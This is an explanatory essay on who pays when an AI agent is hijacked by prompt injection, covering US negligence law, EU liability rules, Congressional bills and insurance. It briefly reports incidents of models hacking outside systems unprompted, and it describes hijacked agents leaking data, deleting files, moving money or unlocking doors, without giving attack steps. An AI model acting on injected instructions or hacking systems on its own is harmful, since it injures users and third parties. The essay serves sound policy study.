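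Many states won't enforce liability caps against claims of gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited the claim to single-digit millions. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta go ahead with a claim of gross negligence. The ruling shows how a cap could fail, though it wasn't a finding against CrowdStrike. A vendor that launched a product with a flaw it had already acknowledged, as Anthropic did with Cowork, would be more exposed to such a claim than a vendor surprised by a new attack.

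### Negligence and the Hand formula

In an ordinary negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula. A precaution is due when

*B* < *PL*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

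Suppose a vendor could close an upload route like Claude's for $50,000, and a wave of thefts through that route would cost users $10 million. While almost nobody knows about the route, the chance of such a wave is 0.2%, so the expected loss, *PL*, is $20,000 and the vendor may reasonably leave the route open. Then a researcher publishes the attack and the chance rises to 2%. *PL* is now $200,000, and a vendor that still does nothing is negligent, although its product hasn't changed.

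The formula favors vendors more when the complaint is about prompt injection in general. No known precaution removes the whole attack class, so a court can't blame a vendor for failing to adopt one. The vendor could still restrict the agent or not sell it, but then *B* includes everything users would lose. If approval prompts waste $50 million of users' time a year and prevent $5 million of losses, leaving them out isn't negligent. A victim's lawyer would therefore do better to argue that the vendor omitted a specific, cheap precaution than to challenge the decision to sell an agent at all.

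A vendor may not escape liability by showing that its competitors omit the same precaution. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two tugs that lost barges of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, which could have picked up the storm warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

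So Anthropic couldn't fully defend itself by showing that Gemini CLI, Cursor's tool and Copilot CLI also start a project's MCP servers after a prompt that defaults to yes. But the tug owners could have bought a working radio, whereas nobody can buy a model that never obeys injected text. A network check tied to the user's own session is available, as the radios were, and Rehberger had described one before Cowork came out. Common practice also remains evidence of what is reasonable, and a jury may hesitate to call every company in an industry careless.

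The vendor could also blame the attacker. US courts often reject that argument when the missing precaution was meant to prevent that kind of crime, as when a hotel doesn't put locks on its doors. It is less certain how they would treat a case involving an AI agent. The law firm Foley & Lardner advises companies to test their models against prompt injection, but considers it unclear whether failing to do so would count as negligence, fall under product liability or not be covered until a new law is passed.

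### The EU's Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and defines software as a product. European victims will soon be able to make a claim by proving that a product was defective and caused the damage, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

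The new rules cover products placed on the EU market from December 9, 2026. The original text applied them to products from "after 9 December", while the old law covered only products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on December 9. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December".

Any individual can claim under the directive, including people like Ana's guests who have no contract with the vendor, but companies can't. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, which matters a great deal for agents.

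| What the hijacked agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| Sends Ana's guest list to a stranger | Probably not, because her data was copied but not destroyed or corrupted |
| Deletes Ana's family photos | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer records | No, because the victim is a company |
| Sends $5,000 from Ana's bank account to a stranger | Probably not, because she lost only money |
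| Unlocks Ana's front door for an intruder who injures her | Yes |

Most of the attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 and 2026 stole data, so the directive would do little for their victims. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful to them, and the directive does not affect their rights under it. The GDPR lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organization that broke the law's rules on protecting personal data.

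For the harms it does cover, the directive removes several defenses available to a vendor in the US. The $100 cap would have no effect, because a contract can't limit what a manufacturer owes the injured person. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the vendor's liability either. The victim's fault can reduce it, so a vendor would probably cite any approval prompt that Ana had accepted.

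A vendor can also be liable for failing to provide updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defense if the defect was within its control and comes from its software or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that can send out updates has that control, so the vendor of a hosted agent would nearly always have it.

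A manufacturer also has a "state of knowledge" defense if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at launch or while the product was under its control. This will rarely help against claims over prompt injection, which has been publicly known since 2022. Showing that nobody could have fixed the defect isn't enough. Countries may also keep existing laws that deny the defense altogether or for particular kinds of product.

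A vendor's better argument is that its agent isn't defective. Courts have to consider how a company presents its product, including the instructions, and clear warnings may lead people to expect less safety from an agent. That argument is plausible when a rare prompt injection gets past good defenses, but weak when users couldn't have noticed the flaw and the vendor could have fixed it in a week.

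The directive also eases the burden of proof that British bank customers could not meet. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to hand over relevant records, such as the log of the agent's web requests. If the vendor doesn't, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect is likely. The vendor can try to rebut either presumption.

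When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. An application vendor is liable for a defective component in its product, and the component's maker can be liable too, unless the fault lies in the design of the finished product. Anthropic and the developers of a tool like LangFlow would probably disagree about whether the MCP flaws lie in MCP itself or in the design of the products that use it. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt.

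Hosted agents appear to be covered. The definition of a product includes software without specifying how it is delivered, and under the preamble, software counts even if people use it through the cloud. The start date leaves a bigger gap, since an agent that went on the EU market in 2025 stays under the 1985 law, which legislators wrote with physical goods in mind. Vendors often put a new model into an existing agent, and courts will have to decide when this creates a new product.

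### The Cyber Resilience Act

The directive provides for compensation after the damage is done. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation 2024/2847, sets security rules for the products themselves. As adopted, it required manufacturers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available.

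This reporting duty begins when criminals exploit a flaw, not when a researcher demonstrates one. It wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the upload flaw unless somebody had exploited it. The rule is meant for attacks like the one on Cline's users.

Most of the Act's other duties are due to begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will then be barred from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" and will have to deal with new ones for a support period that is normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

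Regulators are more likely to apply a ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities to individual flaws than to read it literally, which might outlaw every agent because attackers are known to sometimes hijack them. Under the narrower reading, a company would find it very hard to defend launching a product like Cowork with a flaw it had already confirmed. Breaking the ban could also help victims sue, because courts applying the Product Liability Directive presume a product is defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered.

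The Act covers software that people install and the remote processing it depends on. It would cover Antigravity, which runs on a developer's computer, but probably not an agent that people use only through a website, so the two EU laws treat hosted agents differently.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts doubt that current law makes creators liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one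 could be liable".

That gap is narrower when somebody hijacks an agent, because the attacker is a person with obvious intent. But the attacker may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so victims still need to know whether they can recover anything from the vendor.

Members of Congress have proposed several answers, and none was law in early December 2026.

- The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn, as a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee explains. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a victim normally has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.
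- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It covers hacking by agents, with both civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
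- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious liability regime.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline of it on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws, but not lawsuits by victims. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

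The SAFE AI Act and Hawley's bill both respond to incidents in which models hacked outside systems without an attacker's help, so neither fits Ana's case exactly. Under the SAFE AI draft, her guests look like third parties, but Ana might not count as one because she is the product's user. A court would also have to decide whether the theft was "unintended", since the developer didn't intend it but the stranger did. A recklessness test would protect most vendors unless they had ignored a specific warning. The AI LEAD Act's requirement of an alternative design distinguishes well between the upload route and prompt injection in general. For the upload route, a victim could point to the design Rehberger proposed and Anthropic later built. For prompt injection in general, she would have to argue that something like CaMeL was a reasonable alternative, and the vendor would reply that such a design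 can't handle many of the tasks people buy agents for.

A Senate draft from September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The RISE Act of 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). Buyers might learn something from those disclosures, but a victim like Ana could lose a claim.

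The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, offers state legislatures model bills that would void agreements pushing a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses (Future of Life Institute, 2026) and ban liability waivers and forced arbitration (Future of Life Institute). Until a state passes something similar, a vendor can keep most of its protection from liability by editing its contract terms.

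Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that victims could already sue under state tort law and that the Federal Trade Commission could already use its power over unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Ana couldn't reasonably have avoided the theft, because she had no way to notice the attack. Ohm still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which means victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

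How a US court would treat a hijacked agent is still uncertain. The better-known AI cases involve other problems, such as a chatbot that invented a refund policy, wrongful deaths and the unauthorized practice of law. In the refund case, which involved no attack, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Public cases also give an incomplete picture because companies can settle claims privately or send them to arbitration.

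### When liability improves security

In the earlier example of an email assistant, the best amount to spend on security was $1.9 million, but a vendor that bore only 5% of the loss spent $347,000. Strict liability would make the vendor bear the whole loss, so spending $1.9 million would be in its own interest. A negligence rule could produce the same result if courts required exactly $1.9 million of care, because a vendor could owe damages for every theft unless it spent that much, in which case it would owe nothing.

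To set the right standard of care under a negligence rule, a judge would need to know how much each dollar of security reduces the risk, and nobody knows that for an AI agent. Under strict liability, the judge only needs to know the victims' losses. Strict liability also makes the vendor pay for the $2 million of expected loss that remains after reasonable precautions. Under negligence, a vendor pays for that harm only if it failed to take those precautions, so a careful vendor can ignore it, even when deciding whether to launch the product.

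August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, found that holding vendors liable doesn't always help. They modeled a vendor whose customers have to install its patches, and compared three policies: liability for losses from attacks, liability for customers' patching costs, and government security standards. In the short run, before the vendor can make its software more secure, liability for losses doesn't help. In the long run it can increase both security spending and social welfare, but only if zero-day attacks, which arrive before a patch exists, are sufficiently rare. When they are, government standards can do better than either kind of liability. If zero-day attacks are common and patching costs are fairly low, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of those costs.

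The objection to liability for losses is weaker for hosted agents than the 2011 results suggest. Under the 2011 model, liability seems to suit Claude's upload route, which Anthropic could repair long before any known attack, better than prompt injection, which has no patch for the whole class. But the model was built for software that customers patch themselves, and compensation can make those customers lazier about installing patches. Ana has no patches to install on a hosted assistant. She could still become careless about the permissions she grants, though she has much less influence over the outcome than the vendor does.

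A more common objection is that liability slows down useful products. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls this the strongest argument against strict liability, and replies that developers would only have to pay for the harm they cause. The reply is right if a vendor can charge for its product's benefits. Suppose an agent is worth $100 a year to each user, causes $30 in harm to outsiders, and sells for $20. A liable vendor would lose $10 per user, but it could raise the price to $50 and each user would still gain $50. A developer who gives the agent away can't recover the $30 and might withdraw it, although society gains $70 per user. The EU's exemption for noncommercial open-source software makes sense for this reason.

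Under strict liability, a vendor can still sell agents before anyone has solved prompt injection, but it must pay for the damage they cause.

Liability can favor large companies because some of its costs are fixed. If testing and legal advice cost $2 million, a company with 10,000 customers spends $200 per customer, while one with 10 million spends 20 cents. But a startup can go bankrupt and leave most of a large judgment unpaid, which gives small companies an advantage too. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would reduce that advantage, though startups would then have to find insurers willing to cover them.

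Critics also point out, correctly, that blame is hard to divide when an outsider attacks a product with many layers, but the victim doesn't have to divide it. Under the EU directive, the victim can collect from one responsible company, which can then pursue the others. The companies know who built which part and can agree on their shares in advance by contract. This could also reduce free riding between layers, because a model maker would expect to pay part of the damages.

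### Insurance

Insurers could give vendors a reason to improve security even without new laws, by charging less for safer agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this mostly isn't happening yet. Most of the risk from agents falls under existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Insurers may have to pay for losses caused by a hijacked agent, but they haven't charged for that risk, so a customer with a careless setup pays about the same as a careful one.

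Underwriters may also be too optimistic about how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different groups different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence of overoptimism.

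Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion removes the insurer's uncertainty, but it doesn't reward good security, because companies with excellent controls lose coverage too. Exclusions could still lead businesses to question AI vendors more closely about security, since the businesses would have to pay for the damage from a hijacked agent themselves.

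A few companies sell insurance policies written for AI. AIUC insures agents that pass its certification tests, and the startup Armilla began offering coverage through Lloyd's in 2025 for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Depending on the wording of such a policy, a hijacking might count as expected performance and not trigger a payment if the insurer knew at the start that injections succeed 0.2% of the time.

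Trout and colleagues want insurers to use security tests to set premiums, because agents change too quickly for past losses to be a good guide. Suppose a business faces a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss. The fair premium is $100,000 plus the insurer's costs. If limiting the agent's permissions halved the risk and the insurer recognized this, the business would save $50,000 a year, and a vendor could advertise the discount. But the tests would have to include attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues found developers' own scores far too optimistic, so an insurer that relied on them would give discounts for protection that doesn't exist.

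Shared suppliers make agents harder to insure. If an insurer has 10,000 customers and each has an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, it can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. But three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. If 2,700 of those customers use the same model and attackers find a flaw that works against all of them, the insurer could get 2,700 claims in a week. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at model providers for now. This is prudent, but it would leave businesses uninsured against the flaws they are least able to fix.

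Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if more businesses wanted this kind of insurance. The many coauthors include people from rival insurers, universities and AI companies, and they don't all endorse every claim. Their main historical example, Underwriters Laboratories, is encouraging. Insurers worried about electrical fires founded it in 1894, and it developed safety standards for electrical products. But fires leave obvious damage and a claim to investigate. Ana doesn't know a stranger has her guest list, so she won't file a claim, and her insurer won't learn that the assistant was unsafe.
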